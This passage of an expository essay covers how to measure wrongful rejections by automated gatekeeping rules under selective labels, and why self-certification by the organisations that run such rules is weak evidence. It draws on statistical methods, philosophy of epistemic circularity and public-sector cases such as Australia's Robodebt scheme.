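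Rejected claims need not all have the same chance of selection. If the agency examines 10% of the near misses and 1% of the worst matches, it counts each valid near miss as 10 claims and each valid claim among the worst matches as 100. In general, if claim *i* was selected with probability πᵢ, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the claim is valid and 0 otherwise, the estimated number of wrongful rejections is the sum of *yᵢ*/πᵢ over the sample. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

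The method needs few assumptions when a lottery selects the cases, because the agency knows the probabilities and the selection doesn't depend on information missing from the records. It is weaker when an analyst estimates the probabilities from past human decisions, because the two conditions described above must then hold. A case that had a 0.1% chance of admission also counts as a thousand cases, so a single unusual case can distort the result.

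Weighting cannot account for cases that have no chance of being selected. Suppose 5,000 of the closed claims lack an identity number, and the agency decides never to open them. It runs its 2% lottery on the other 15,000, examines 300 and finds 45 valid, which gives an estimate of 2,250 wrongful rejections in that group. The estimated total is then between 2,250 and 7,250, because anywhere from none to all of the 5,000 unopened claims might be valid. De-Arteaga and colleagues give a real example from New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If no judge releases anyone in that group, there are no outcomes to weight.

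There are also ethical limits on using a lottery. Few people would accept one that releases potentially violent defendants so that a court can learn from what they do. The benefits agency's lottery, by contrast, takes a few weeks of officials' time and gives 60 people money they were entitled to.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

When nobody will run a lottery, differences between decision-makers can sometimes provide some of the same information. Suppose the agency had two offices and sent each claim to one of them at random. The northern office closes 20 of every 100 claims and finds 76 valid claims among the rest. The southern office closes 10 and finds 84 valid claims. Both offices receive the same mix of claims, so at least 84 in every 100 must be valid, and the northern office must be closing at least 8 valid claims per 100. It might be closing as many as 18, because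 nobody has examined the 10 claims that the southern office closed, and all of them could be valid.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a version of this comparison, called contraction, to test algorithms against judges. Kleinberg and colleagues used a similar approach in New York, where the judge who heard a case depended largely on who was working in the courtroom that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew, and asked what would have happened if an algorithm had detained the riskiest of them until the two groups' release rates matched.

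The stricter judges reduced failures to appear by 9.9% compared with the lenient ones. The algorithm would have reduced them by 20.1% while detaining the same number of people as the stricter judges. It only added detentions to those the lenient judges had already ordered, so the comparison did not require guessing what defendants the lenient judges had jailed would have done if released.

This comparison is valid only if judges receive similar cases and if released defendants whom the algorithm rates alike are about equally risky whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. The second condition would fail if lenient judges were especially good at spotting danger that the records don't show. Chen, Li and Mao develop a more formal version of the approach in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023). They treat the assignment of a decision-maker as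 an instrument, something that affects whether a case is accepted but has no other connection with its outcome.

The method provides no direct evidence about the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained. To estimate what would happen if an algorithm made every release decision, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in outcomes for jailed defendants using released defendants with similar records. They calculated from this that New York could jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. They found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges could see that was missing from the data, but the 42% figure still depends on more guesswork than the comparison between judges.

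*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* starts from an imaginary judge who receives random cases and releases nearly everyone. The misconduct rate among the people she released would be close to the average for all defendants. Real judges are stricter, so an analyst has to extrapolate from their results to estimate hers. The estimate is more reliable if some real judges come close to releasing everyone.

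An organisation with a single automated threshold has no lenient decision-makers to learn from, but it can learn from a change in the threshold. Now that Fannie Mae has dropped its minimum credit score of 620, lenders can gradually learn how borrowers with scores of 610 repay, though only those whom the rest of the system approves. But borrowers and interest rates also change over time, so comparing loans from before and after the change is less convincing than assigning cases at random.

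### Bounds and how to narrow them

An auditor who makes no assumptions can still report the range of 0 to 20,000 wrongful rejections. This range is always correct if officials judged the admitted claims correctly, and it is occasionally enough to show whether the agency complied. If the limit were 25% of valid claims, the agency could prove compliance without reviewing any closed claims, because the rule can't have closed more than 20.8%.

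However, the range can never show that the rule wrongly rejected anyone. Its lower end is always zero because every rejected claim could have been invalid. An organisation that never examines its rejected cases therefore can't be proved wrong from its own figures, which gives it a reason not to examine them.

Liu and colleagues learn more from such ranges by comparing rules. For certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they can sometimes show that another algorithm would be more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. That would be a strong finding for a regulator. The test can't rule out the existing algorithm if it might be the best available under some possible set of missing outcomes. Getting a single estimate instead of a range still requires the earlier conditions about recorded features and some chance of admission for everyone.

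Another way to narrow the range is to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose 90% of claims with a match score of 60 are valid, and the agency is confident that this percentage changes by at most one point for each point of match score. Then between 80% and 100% of claims with a score of 50 are valid. If *x* is a rejected case, *x′* an admitted one, and *L* the fastest rate at which the probability of validity can change, the rule is

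P(Y=1 | x′) − *L*·|x − x′| ≤ P(Y=1 | x) ≤ P(Y=1 | x′) + *L*·|x − x′|,

with the limits cut off at 0 and 1. Valdrighi and colleagues used limits of this kind in their lending simulation and trained the model against the least favourable outcomes within them. By the end, the average limits for rejected applicants were about 16% and 24%, and the method came closer than any of its competitors to the model that full information would have produced.

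*L* is difficult to choose. If validity drops suddenly just below the threshold, a value of *L* that fits the admitted claims will be too small, and the limits will be wrong. The simulation's main results assumed that the lender knew *L*. The paper acknowledges that nobody can learn *L* from accepted cases alone when the rule is a fixed threshold, and a further experiment used an estimate from a small set of applicants accepted at random. So even this remedy works best when some cases are accepted at random.

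### Relying on experts who agree

De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using human judgement to fill in the missing outcomes of cases that nobody admits. If experts almost always reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes they are right and records the outcome of each such case as "negative". The analyst then trains a model on these cases together with the admitted ones, and can weight the admitted ones to correct for the remaining selection bias.

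Researchers tried filling in missing outcomes in data on 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, which receives over 15,000 calls a year. They could see whether a child was placed outside the home within two years only if call workers had decided to investigate. They added the uninvestigated cases that had less than a 5% estimated chance of investigation, assuming that the workers had been right to reject them. On the real data, this made no difference to the model's overall performance, probably because there were few such cases. It helped considerably on partly artificial data, but the researchers had built that data so that confident rejections were always correct. They therefore couldn't use it to check whether such rejections are correct in real life.

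The approach depends on that assumption. The assumption is sensible when a doctor doesn't order a scan for a patient with a cold. It would be a mistake for the widow whose surname doesn't match the official record if every official at the agency has learned to treat a different surname as a sign of fraud. Their agreement would then enter the training data as truth. De-Arteaga and colleagues recognised that experts may agree because they share a misconception, but left this problem to later work. In the simulations of a 2021 follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, the approach gave the best results with selective labels in every case except its known failure mode.

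An auditor can use expert agreement without trusting it. If a model trained on admitted cases predicts that many cases the experts confidently rejected are valid, either the model or the experts must be wrong about those cases, and the auditor can review those files first.

### Evidence that leaves no record

Errors in evidence rules are harder to detect. An agency that closes 20,000 claims knows how many it closed, but it may not know how many documents its software ignored. When the software ignores a document, the claim still goes forward, and an official decides it from a file that looks complete.

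Missing records could also make the counts for admitted claims wrong. Officials judged 4,000 of the 80,000 admitted claims invalid. If the software had dropped supporting letters from some of those 4,000 files, some of those claims were valid. If it had dropped records that counted against other claimants, some of the 76,000 claims judged valid were not. The valid share of all claims could then be below 76% or above 96%, and the agency couldn't tell by how much without knowing what was missing.

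What a reviewer can do about these errors depends on what records remain. If the software logs each item it discards, the reviewer can restore the items in a random sample of files and ask an official who hasn't seen the earlier decision to decide again. If the software deletes the items, the reviewer can't count them, although claimants may have kept copies. If the agency never asked for a certain kind of document, the reviewer would have to ask claimants what they could have sent.

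Discarding evidence can sometimes improve decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model to predict New York judges' decisions using only recorded facts, such as charges and criminal history. Releasing defendants in order of their predicted chance of release gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. Other influences on the judges, perhaps a defendant's appearance or their own mood, seem to have made their decisions worse on average, and an evidence rule that excluded those influences might have helped. But the researchers could test this only because the court had recorded the outcomes of the people it released. A benefits agency that checks its decisions against the same incomplete files it used to make them has no comparable test.

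### What remains for an outsider

An organisation can use all of these remedies itself and is usually better placed to do so than an outsider, partly because it can start a lottery without anyone's permission. An outsider doing the whole exercise would probably be slower and understand the claims less well.

But the agency also chooses the method. It could assume that its experienced officials are right about poorly matched claims and report almost no wrongful rejections, run the lottery and report 3,000, or assume nothing and report a range of 0 to 20,000. A statistician could defend any of these, but in this example only the lottery would show that the agency had broken a 2% limit. An outsider can ask which assumption produced the published figure and whether the agency chose it before seeing the results.

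An outsider can also check the lottery. The list of closed claims may be incomplete, for example because forms with an empty mandatory field were never recorded as claims. Officials may have quietly excluded claims they considered hopeless from the lottery. The officials who examine the sample may also share the assumption behind the rule, so it helps to have someone else examine some of the same files without knowing what the officials decided.

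An organisation may also stop collecting the results that could show its rule is wrong. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) studies a simplified decision-maker, such as a lender, that cannot tell applicants apart and learns only from those it accepts. If the lender values early profits more than later ones, its best policy is to stop accepting applicants once the results fall below a certain level. It then receives no more results, so it never reconsiders, even if the early defaults were bad luck and most later applicants would have repaid. If the lender cares only about its average return over an unlimited period, it should always keep some chance of accepting people. Real organisations have budgets and annual targets, so they may well stop too early for the people they turn away. An outsider with the power to make them keep accepting a sample of applicants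 could prevent that.

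## Can a system certify its own rules?

The benefits agency could announce tomorrow that its admission rule is adequate, and point out that officials found 95% of the examined claims valid. This would be self-certification, a declaration by a system or the organisation that runs it that its own rules are good enough. The argument against relying on such a declaration has three premises and a conclusion:

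1. Certifying that a rule is adequate requires evidence of how it performs and a standard to judge it by.
2. In self-certification, the rule under test or its authors select both the evidence and the standard.
3. A test cannot reveal the errors that this selection removes.
4. A favourable result is therefore weak evidence that the rule is adequate.

The agency's announcement fits this pattern. The rule determined what evidence was available by closing 20,000 claims before anyone examined them. Management chose the standard by reporting how many admitted claims were valid instead of how many valid claims the rule had closed. The agency could have made the same announcement even if the rule had closed 10,000 valid claims. This doesn't require dishonesty, since managers may sincerely believe that 95% is a good result.

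### The fuel gauge that confirms itself

Philosophers call an argument epistemically circular if it defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source. The best-known example is Jonathan Vogel's, from 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* discusses. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that works well, but she has never checked it and has no other information about her fuel level. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matches the tank. She does the same on other days, builds up a perfect record for the gauge, and infers that it is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping.

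Most philosophers agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge, but they disagree about where she went wrong. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, breaks her reasoning into steps. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, she seems justified in believing that the reading was correct, because that follows from what she believes. If this holds on each of ten days, she seems justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in that time, which would normally be good evidence that it is reliable. Anyone who rejects her conclusion must reject one of these steps or her starting point.

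Barnett rejects the starting point, arguing that people need prior reason to think a source reliable before they are justified in trusting it on anything. Stewart Cohen similarly argued in 2002 that if people can gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable, it becomes too easy for them to know that it is reliable.

Another diagnosis is that Roxanne's test could not have gone badly. Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, calls this a "no-lose investigation", one that can support a conclusion but can never undermine it. Probability theory rules out such a thing. If *A* means that a rule is adequate, then

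P(A) = P(A | pass) P(pass) + P(A | fail) P(fail).

If the test can only return a pass, P(pass) is 1 and P(A | pass) equals P(A), so passing doesn't change the probability of A.

The benefits agency would repeat Roxanne's mistake if it recorded every closed claim as invalid and then reported that its rule had closed no valid claims. It would be checking the rule's decisions against records based only on those decisions.

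### Does certification always need evidence?

One objection to the first premise is that people have to trust some things without evidence. Nobody can check their perception or memory without using perception or memory. The philosopher Crispin Wright concludes that we are entitled to trust them by default, because we could not investigate anything otherwise. An agency might claim a similar entitlement to trust its matching rule.

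But this defence applies only to what an inquiry cannot do without. The agency can investigate a closed claim without using its matching rule, by asking an official to open the file, so it doesn't need to take the rule on trust.

A better objection concerns rules that a statute dictates. If the law says that nobody under 67 may claim a certain pension, the agency can show that a rule closing younger people's claims is lawful by comparing the rule with the statute, without sampling closed claims. This comparison still uses a standard (the statute) and evidence (the rule's wording), so the premise holds if "evidence" includes the rule's text. The agency can reasonably certify that the rule matches the statute because anyone can repeat the comparison. It would need other evidence to find out how many claims it closed because its records gave the wrong date of birth.

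### Data from outside the system

The second premise is the easiest to attack. An agency can test its rule on data that neither the rule nor the people who wrote it produced, such as tax records or the decisions of an appeal tribunal, and a legislature can set the standard. If both happen, the premise is largely false and the argument is much weaker.

How much it loses depends on where the data come from. Suppose the agency takes the closed claim of the widow who went back to her maiden name, checks it against tax records, and finds that her surname doesn't match there either. If the tax office copied its names from the same official register the agency used, the second check adds no independent evidence.

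Appeals have a different limitation, which is that they test only the decisions people contest. Suppose 500 people whose claims the agency closed appeal to a tribunal, and 300 of them win. The agency had no control over those judgments, and they prove that the rule closed at least 300 valid claims. But the other 19,500 people did not appeal, perhaps because they had no case or didn't know they could, so the agency would be wrong to report 300 as the total number of valid claims closed.

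The agency also chooses which outside data to use. If it tries tax records, appeal results and a survey of claimants, and reports only the most favourable, it has still selected the evidence. The premise should therefore say that in self-certification, the rule or the people who wrote it select at least part of the evidence or the standard. A favourable result is weaker evidence for the rule when they select more of either.

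### Self-tests that fail

Self-testing can be informative, because systems sometimes fail their own tests. Suppose one of the agency's rules closes any claim without a tax number, and another sends every refugee's claim to an official. These rules conflict when a refugee has no tax number. Software can detect the conflict without help from anyone outside the agency, and the agency would probably want to know about it before launch.

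Repeating a test can also reveal errors. Suppose the software makes a random mistake on one claim in ten. If the agency runs each claim twice, the two results will differ when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

In a batch of 100 claims, about 18 would get inconsistent results. Now suppose the software never makes random mistakes but always closes the claims of people who have changed their surname. Running these claims twice gives the same wrong result both times, so the test doesn't detect the error.

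The same distinction arises in the philosophical debate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman suggested that we would notice if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. But we might go on trusting it if it were systematically unreliable.

A system can therefore fail its own tests without contradicting the third premise, which is only about errors that the selection removes. Comparing two rules can reveal a contradiction between them, but it can't reveal that the widow's claim is valid, because the rules can agree with each other and both be wrong about her. Hadley's benchmark for CANONIC, described earlier, is also compatible with the premise. His gates failed a test he designed himself, but the test compared them with labels that did not come from the gates, so the rules under test had not selected all the evidence.

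### A defence of circular support

Some philosophers think that circular arguments can support their conclusions. The most influential defence of this view, *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986), considers whether people can use their senses to show that their senses are reliable. A researcher might collect many cases in which someone believed there was a tree in front of them, look to see whether there was one, and find that 97% of the beliefs were true. This argument is circular because the researcher relies on sight to check the beliefs.

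Alston distinguishes this from logical circularity, in which the conclusion is itself one of the premises. "Sense perception is reliable" is not among the beliefs about trees, but the researcher assumes it in practice by trusting each observation. Alston argues that the researcher can still gain justification for the conclusion if this principle is true: a belief based on sense experience in the usual way is justified unless there is a strong reason against it. The observations are then justified before anyone has justified the claim that perception is reliable, and the researcher can infer that claim from them by ordinary induction.

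He also argues that demanding more would lead to an endless series of requirements. If an observation were justified only when the observer was also justified in thinking observation reliable, the same demand would apply to that larger set of conditions, and so on. At some point it must be enough that the right conditions hold.

Alston holds that such arguments can't persuade anyone who really doubts the source, because that person will doubt the premises too. He later conceded that a believer in crystal balls could make the same defence, because if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own track record can show that it is. The defence therefore doesn't help anyone tell a good source from a bad one. Michael Bergmann adds that a person who has reason to doubt a source cannot remove the doubt with beliefs that came from it.

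Others think Alston conceded too little. Patrick Bondy argues that both Alston's and Bergmann's defences face important difficulties, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that accepting Alston's view has greater drawbacks than he realised.

Even if Alston is right, his defence gives the public little reason to accept a self-certificate. It might mean that an agency with a good rule is justified in trusting that rule, but an agency with a bad rule could publish the same certificate, and a claimant reading it couldn't tell which kind of agency she was dealing with. People usually ask for a certificate because they don't yet know whether to trust the organisation, and Alston accepts that circular arguments are no use for persuading someone who doubts the source.

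Circularity is also easier to avoid with a gatekeeping rule than with sense perception. Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise convincing argument for its reliability has to use that source. Perception is plausibly basic, so people have to tolerate some circularity or give up on showing that it is reliable. A matching rule isn't basic, because an official can examine a claim without it. The agency can therefore avoid the circularity by doing some extra work.

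### How much a favourable result is worth

The argument could support a strong conclusion, that self-certification is worthless, or a weaker one, that it can never be enough on its own. The strong conclusion is false unless the test, like Roxanne's, is a no-lose investigation, meaning one that can support the claim being tested but never count against it.

Barnett's other example illustrates the difference. Raymond visits an island where knights always answer questions correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He meets a stranger, asks whether he is a knight, and believes him when he says yes. This is plainly a poor method, since a knave would also say yes. But a fool would say yes only half the time. If the three types are equally common, the probability that the stranger is a knight after he says yes is

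(1/3 × 1) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 40%.

It was 33% before Raymond asked. His question ruled out some of the fools and none of the knaves, so he has learned a little, though not nearly enough to trust the stranger.

The benefits agency's self-test works in much the same way. Suppose an observer initially thinks the rule has a 50% chance of being adequate. The self-test passes every adequate rule and catches 20% of inadequate ones, mostly through contradictions and random errors. If the rule passes, the probability that it is adequate rises to

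(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 55.6%.

If the rule fails, the observer can be certain that it is inadequate, because in this example an adequate rule never fails. A failed self-test can therefore be much stronger evidence than a passed one, and organisations have good reason to run such tests even if outsiders should give little weight to a pass.

A favourable result from an agency's self-test would be stronger evidence than 55.6% suggests if the agency had run many earlier self-tests and they had usually turned out to be right. But someone must have established that they were right. If outside reviewers did, the agency's credibility depends on their work. If the agency did so itself, its record is no better supported than that of Roxanne's gauge.

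### Why Gödel's theorem does not settle the question

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits what certain formal theories can prove about their own consistency, but it does not show that no system can certify itself. A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. Gödel proved that if such a theory is consistent, contains enough basic arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then it cannot prove the standard arithmetical statement of its own consistency, which means in effect that nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms.

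Most gatekeeping rules are not theories of this kind. For example, a rule that closes any claim with a match score below 50 does not prove theorems about arithmetic. If a set of rules depends on 20 yes-or-no facts about a claim, those facts have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible combinations, and a computer can check the rules for conflicts in every one.

A consistent set of rules can still be inadequate. Suppose the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, adding the false axiom that they are inconsistent would still produce a consistent theory. Similarly, the agency's surname rule never contradicts itself, but it closes the widow's valid claim.

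The theorem also concerns proof, whereas the agency needs evidence about its claimants. It doesn't prevent the agency from reviewing a random sample of closed claims and counting the valid ones.

Gödel's theorem also gives no reason to prefer an outside auditor. A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is consistent, but the stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either. An inconsistent theory can prove anything, including that it is consistent, so a theory's proof of its own consistency would not reassure anyone who doubted it. That is a good reason to be wary of systems that certify their own rules, but it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

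### Judging one's own cause

Another argument against self-certification is conflict of interest. English courts have long held that nobody should be a judge in their own cause. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), the College of Physicians had fined and imprisoned Thomas Bonham for practising medicine in London without its licence. The judge Edward Coke objected that the College could not be both judge and party, since it stood to receive half of any fine.

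The rule against judging one's own case doesn't require proof that the judge was biased. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case. The Lords did not suggest that the shares had influenced him.

Circularity and conflict of interest are different problems. Roxanne's argument is circular even though she gains nothing from a favourable verdict on her gauge. The benefits agency could have a conflict of interest even if its evidence is not circular. Suppose it follows all the recommendations in the previous sections. The legislature sets a 2% limit on the share of valid claims that the rule may close, and a lottery selects 400 of the 20,000 closed claims for examination, so the evidence is no longer circular. Officials find that 25 claims are clearly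 valid, 360 are clearly invalid, and 15 are doubtful because a document is hard to read.

If the agency treats the doubtful claims as invalid, it estimates that the rule closed 25 × 50 = 1,250 valid claims, or 1.6% of all valid claims, and the rule passes. If it treats them as valid, the estimate is 40 × 50 = 2,000, or 2.6%, and the rule fails. Each official could judge each document honestly, but managers who would have to pay thousands of extra claims have a reason to prefer the interpretation that lets the rule pass.

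Even if a test is not circular, an interested organisation can repeat it until it gets the result it wants. Suppose an inadequate rule has a 10% chance of passing a well-designed test by luck. If the organisation runs the test five times on separate samples and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

The agency also has an interest in accuracy, because wrongful rejections lead to appeals and bad publicity, and this may make the agency test itself more honestly. But people who never appeal create neither, so that interest is weakest for the claimants whom the agency's rule is most likely to hide. An insider may also know the claims better than any outsider. That is a good reason to ask for the insider's evidence, but it doesn't require letting the insider judge the rule.

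### When a human checks each decision

Another reply is that an organisation needn't certify its rules if a person checks each decision. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on this idea in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis had been convicted of attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, both in relation to a drive-by shooting. The judge who sentenced him to six years in prison had seen his scores from COMPAS, commercial software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

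Loomis could see his scores and his answers to the questionnaire, but the company treated its method as a trade secret. He argued that this kept him from challenging the scores' accuracy and that he had a right to an individual sentence. The court ruled against him. It noted that outside studies had assessed the scores' accuracy, and it required future scores to carry warnings about the software's possible shortcomings. It also held that a score could inform a sentence but not determine it, and it expected judges to use their discretion when a score seemed wrong.

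COMPAS includes an evidence rule, because its designers chose which facts about a defendant would count towards a score. Some of the questions are about school grades and the difficulty of finding a job. A judge can give the score less weight, but without knowing how much each answer contributed, she can't remove the effect of a fact that should not have counted. Someone has to exclude any such fact before the score reaches her.

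Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, finds a contradiction in the ruling. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the scores. But scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use scores that may never change a sentence.

Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People tend to defer to automated advice, and when they override it, they often make the decision worse. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Judges in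 several American jurisdictions frequently detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

However, Green cites a study of the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County which found that staff were able to override many of an algorithm's errors. Forbidding overrides altogether would be a mistake, because an algorithm that is more accurate than people on average can still be wrong about cases where a person has information it lacks. But an organisation should show that its staff can catch such errors before relying on them to do so.

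A human check is particularly weak against errors in an admission rule. Officials at the benefits agency already examine all 80,000 admitted claims, but this does not help the people whose claims the rule closed. Suppose officials must also approve every closure, and the rule has closed 3,000 of 79,000 valid claims. To bring wrongful closures down to the 2% limit, officials would have to spot at least 1,420 of the 3,000, or 47%. They would be working from files that the software had already labelled as poor matches and that lacked any document an evidence rule had removed.

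Green proposes replacing this kind of oversight with "institutional oversight." An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. It would have to test the algorithm rigorously and, if people were to work with it, show experimentally that they could oversee it effectively. The agency would then publish its report, and could not use the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved it. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get City Council approval before using surveillance technology.

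Green's proposal moves responsibility from the official at the desk to the people who chose the system. This is an improvement because those people can change the system's rules. He would also let a trustworthy algorithm make most of the decisions that need little human discretion, and would keep an untrustworthy one out of decisions that need a lot.

But the agency would still write the report that everyone else relies on. If it left out the closed claims, a city council might approve the rule without noticing. The council can decide democratically whether a 2% limit is acceptable, but to find out whether the rule meets that limit, it would need someone to examine the claims independently, both before approval and after the system was in use.

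### Who audits the auditor?

Auditors have gatekeeping rules too. An auditor of the benefits agency decides which closed claims to sample, which documents count as proof and which complaints to pursue. If the agency can't certify its own rules, she can't certify hers either. A second auditor could examine her rules, but he would have rules of his own, and so would anyone who examined his.

Alston found the same difficulty with beliefs. Suppose someone wants to show that a belief is justified, then that each reason for it is justified, and so on until no question is left. They must either continue forever or return to a source they have already relied on. Alston concluded that nobody can complete this task for any belief, but he did not infer that no belief is justified, or that there is any particular belief we cannot check. He compared this to tying something down. We can tie it as securely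 as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

His argument was about beliefs rather than institutions, but it suggests a sensible response to the regress of auditors. Anyone can check a particular auditor's rules when there is reason to, and an audit can be useful even though nobody can check every auditor's rules at once.

In the earlier example, the agency's rule had a 55.6% chance of being adequate after it passed the self-test. Suppose an outside audit passes 95% of adequate rules and 30% of inadequate ones. If the rule passes this audit, the probability that it is adequate rises to 80%. Passing a second audit with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the first's, raises it to 93%, and passing a third such audit would bring it to about 98%. Each audit adds evidence even though no one has certified the auditors, but the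 probability never reaches 100%.

But if the second auditor uses the same method as the first, makes the same mistakes and always reaches the same verdict, the probability stays at 80% no matter how many times the agency hires him.

A check therefore needs to be independent of what it checks. Roxanne could test her fuel gauge by putting a dipstick in the tank. Titelbaum points out that philosophers often recommend an independent check like this but say very little about what makes it independent. Part of what makes the dipstick independent is that it goes wrong for different reasons than the gauge does. Roxanne might misread the dipstick, but a fault in the gauge's wiring will not affect it. If she had marked the levels on the dipstick by copying them from the gauge, she would learn almost nothing new from it.

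Two fallible checks can also expose errors when their results differ. Suppose an agency official and an outside auditor separately read the same 400 closed claims and disagree about whether 30 of them are valid. If each claim is either valid or not, one of the two must be wrong about each disputed claim. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so at least one of them has made 15 or more. Establishing this doesn't require a perfect third reviewer, and the disagreements identify which 30 files to review next.

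## Public agencies that judged their own rules

Several public agencies have learned from bad experience that an organisation's favourable verdict on its own rules is weak evidence that they are adequate. The cases below include four agencies that used a faulty rule on hundreds or thousands of people, a government department that would not show its rule to outsiders, and a city that tested its own system and then abandoned it.

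Known scandals can show how a fault gets past the people who were supposed to find it, but they do not show how often internal review fails, because they are a biased sample. Suppose agencies write 200 seriously faulty rules, and internal reviewers catch 180 of them before launch. Nobody reports on those 180, so the public sees 20 failures and no successes. The public would see the same thing if agencies had written only 20 faulty rules and internal reviewers had caught none, even though reviewers caught 90% of the faulty rules in the first case. The sample also leaves out faults that nobody has exposed.

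| Case | Gatekeeping rule | Earlier check | Who exposed the fault | Period of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Averaged annual income counts as evidence of fortnightly income | Lawyers advised in 2014 that this was not lawful | Claimants and a tribunal | 2015 to November 2019 |
| MiDAS, Michigan | Wages averaged over a quarter count as evidence of work in each week | No active human oversight | Claimants, the state auditor, and a state and federal review | October 2013 to August 2015 |
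| Child benefit, UK | A travel record is enough to suspend payments, without a check for UK employment | A pilot that had included the employment check | Claimants, journalists and MPs | August to October 2025 |
| Targeted Compliance Framework, Australia | A job seeker's circumstances do not count when the system cancels payments | Quality assurance at two agencies, which missed the fault | The department that ran it, after two years | April 2022 to July 2024 |
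| Marriage triage tool, UK | Couples who fail an automated test face investigation | Unclear | Campaigners found the tool but could not obtain its criteria | Since April 2019 |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | A model selects benefit applications for further investigation | The city tested for bias | The city | Pilot only |

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover benefits overpaid from the financial year 2010–11 onward. According to the report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, it relied heavily on "income averaging". The Department of Human Services (DHS) took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and treated the result as evidence of the person's earnings in each fortnight. Benefits depended on fortnightly income, so this evidence rule could produce a false debt even when the annual figure was correct.

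Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and claims a benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing and truthfully reports that. Averaging her annual earnings gives 26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden 13,000 dollars while on benefit.

To see what she would owe, suppose the benefit is 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 200 (invented figures). She was entitled to the full 600, but averaging would allow her only

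600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = 200 dollars.

The scheme would therefore demand 13 × 400 = 5,200 dollars from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount all year. But someone who claimed benefits for only part of a year probably had uneven earnings, so the rule was least reliable for many of the people DHS applied it to.

The government could have known this before the scheme began. In June 2014, DHS described the plan in an internal minute without identifying legislation as an obstacle. The Department of Social Services (DSS) sought its own legal advice and learned in November that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the royal commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to DHS at the time.

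Later legal advice inside the government seems to have relied on a circular argument. In a passage quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the royal commission describes an apparent assumption that if averaging produced a debt, the person must have failed to report a change in income. The commission called this "an extraordinary assumption". By that reasoning, the 13,000 dollars that the woman in the example had supposedly hidden would prove that she had misreported her earnings, although only the averaging suggested that she had hidden anything.

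From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made a series of decisions on claimants' debts that questioned the legal basis for averaging, according to Bill Shorten in *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Shorten was a minister in the government that set up the commission, and he blamed earlier governments. The departments could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public, but they did not. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the commission's finding that DHS felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and went on averaging. DSS avoided the bad publicity that would have followed if the public had known what the decisions said and how many there were.

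The tribunal could cancel one person's debt without changing the rule that had produced it. The official who managed the appeals branch told the commission that she had not read the 2014 legal advice. She also said that her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions a year for each employee. Even if the branch had no time to read them all, a few people could have read a random sample and noticed that the tribunal kept making the same objection.

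Outside watchdogs did not stop the scheme quickly either. It was already under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. It survived several inquiries by oversight bodies, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The royal commission also criticised the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, according to barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

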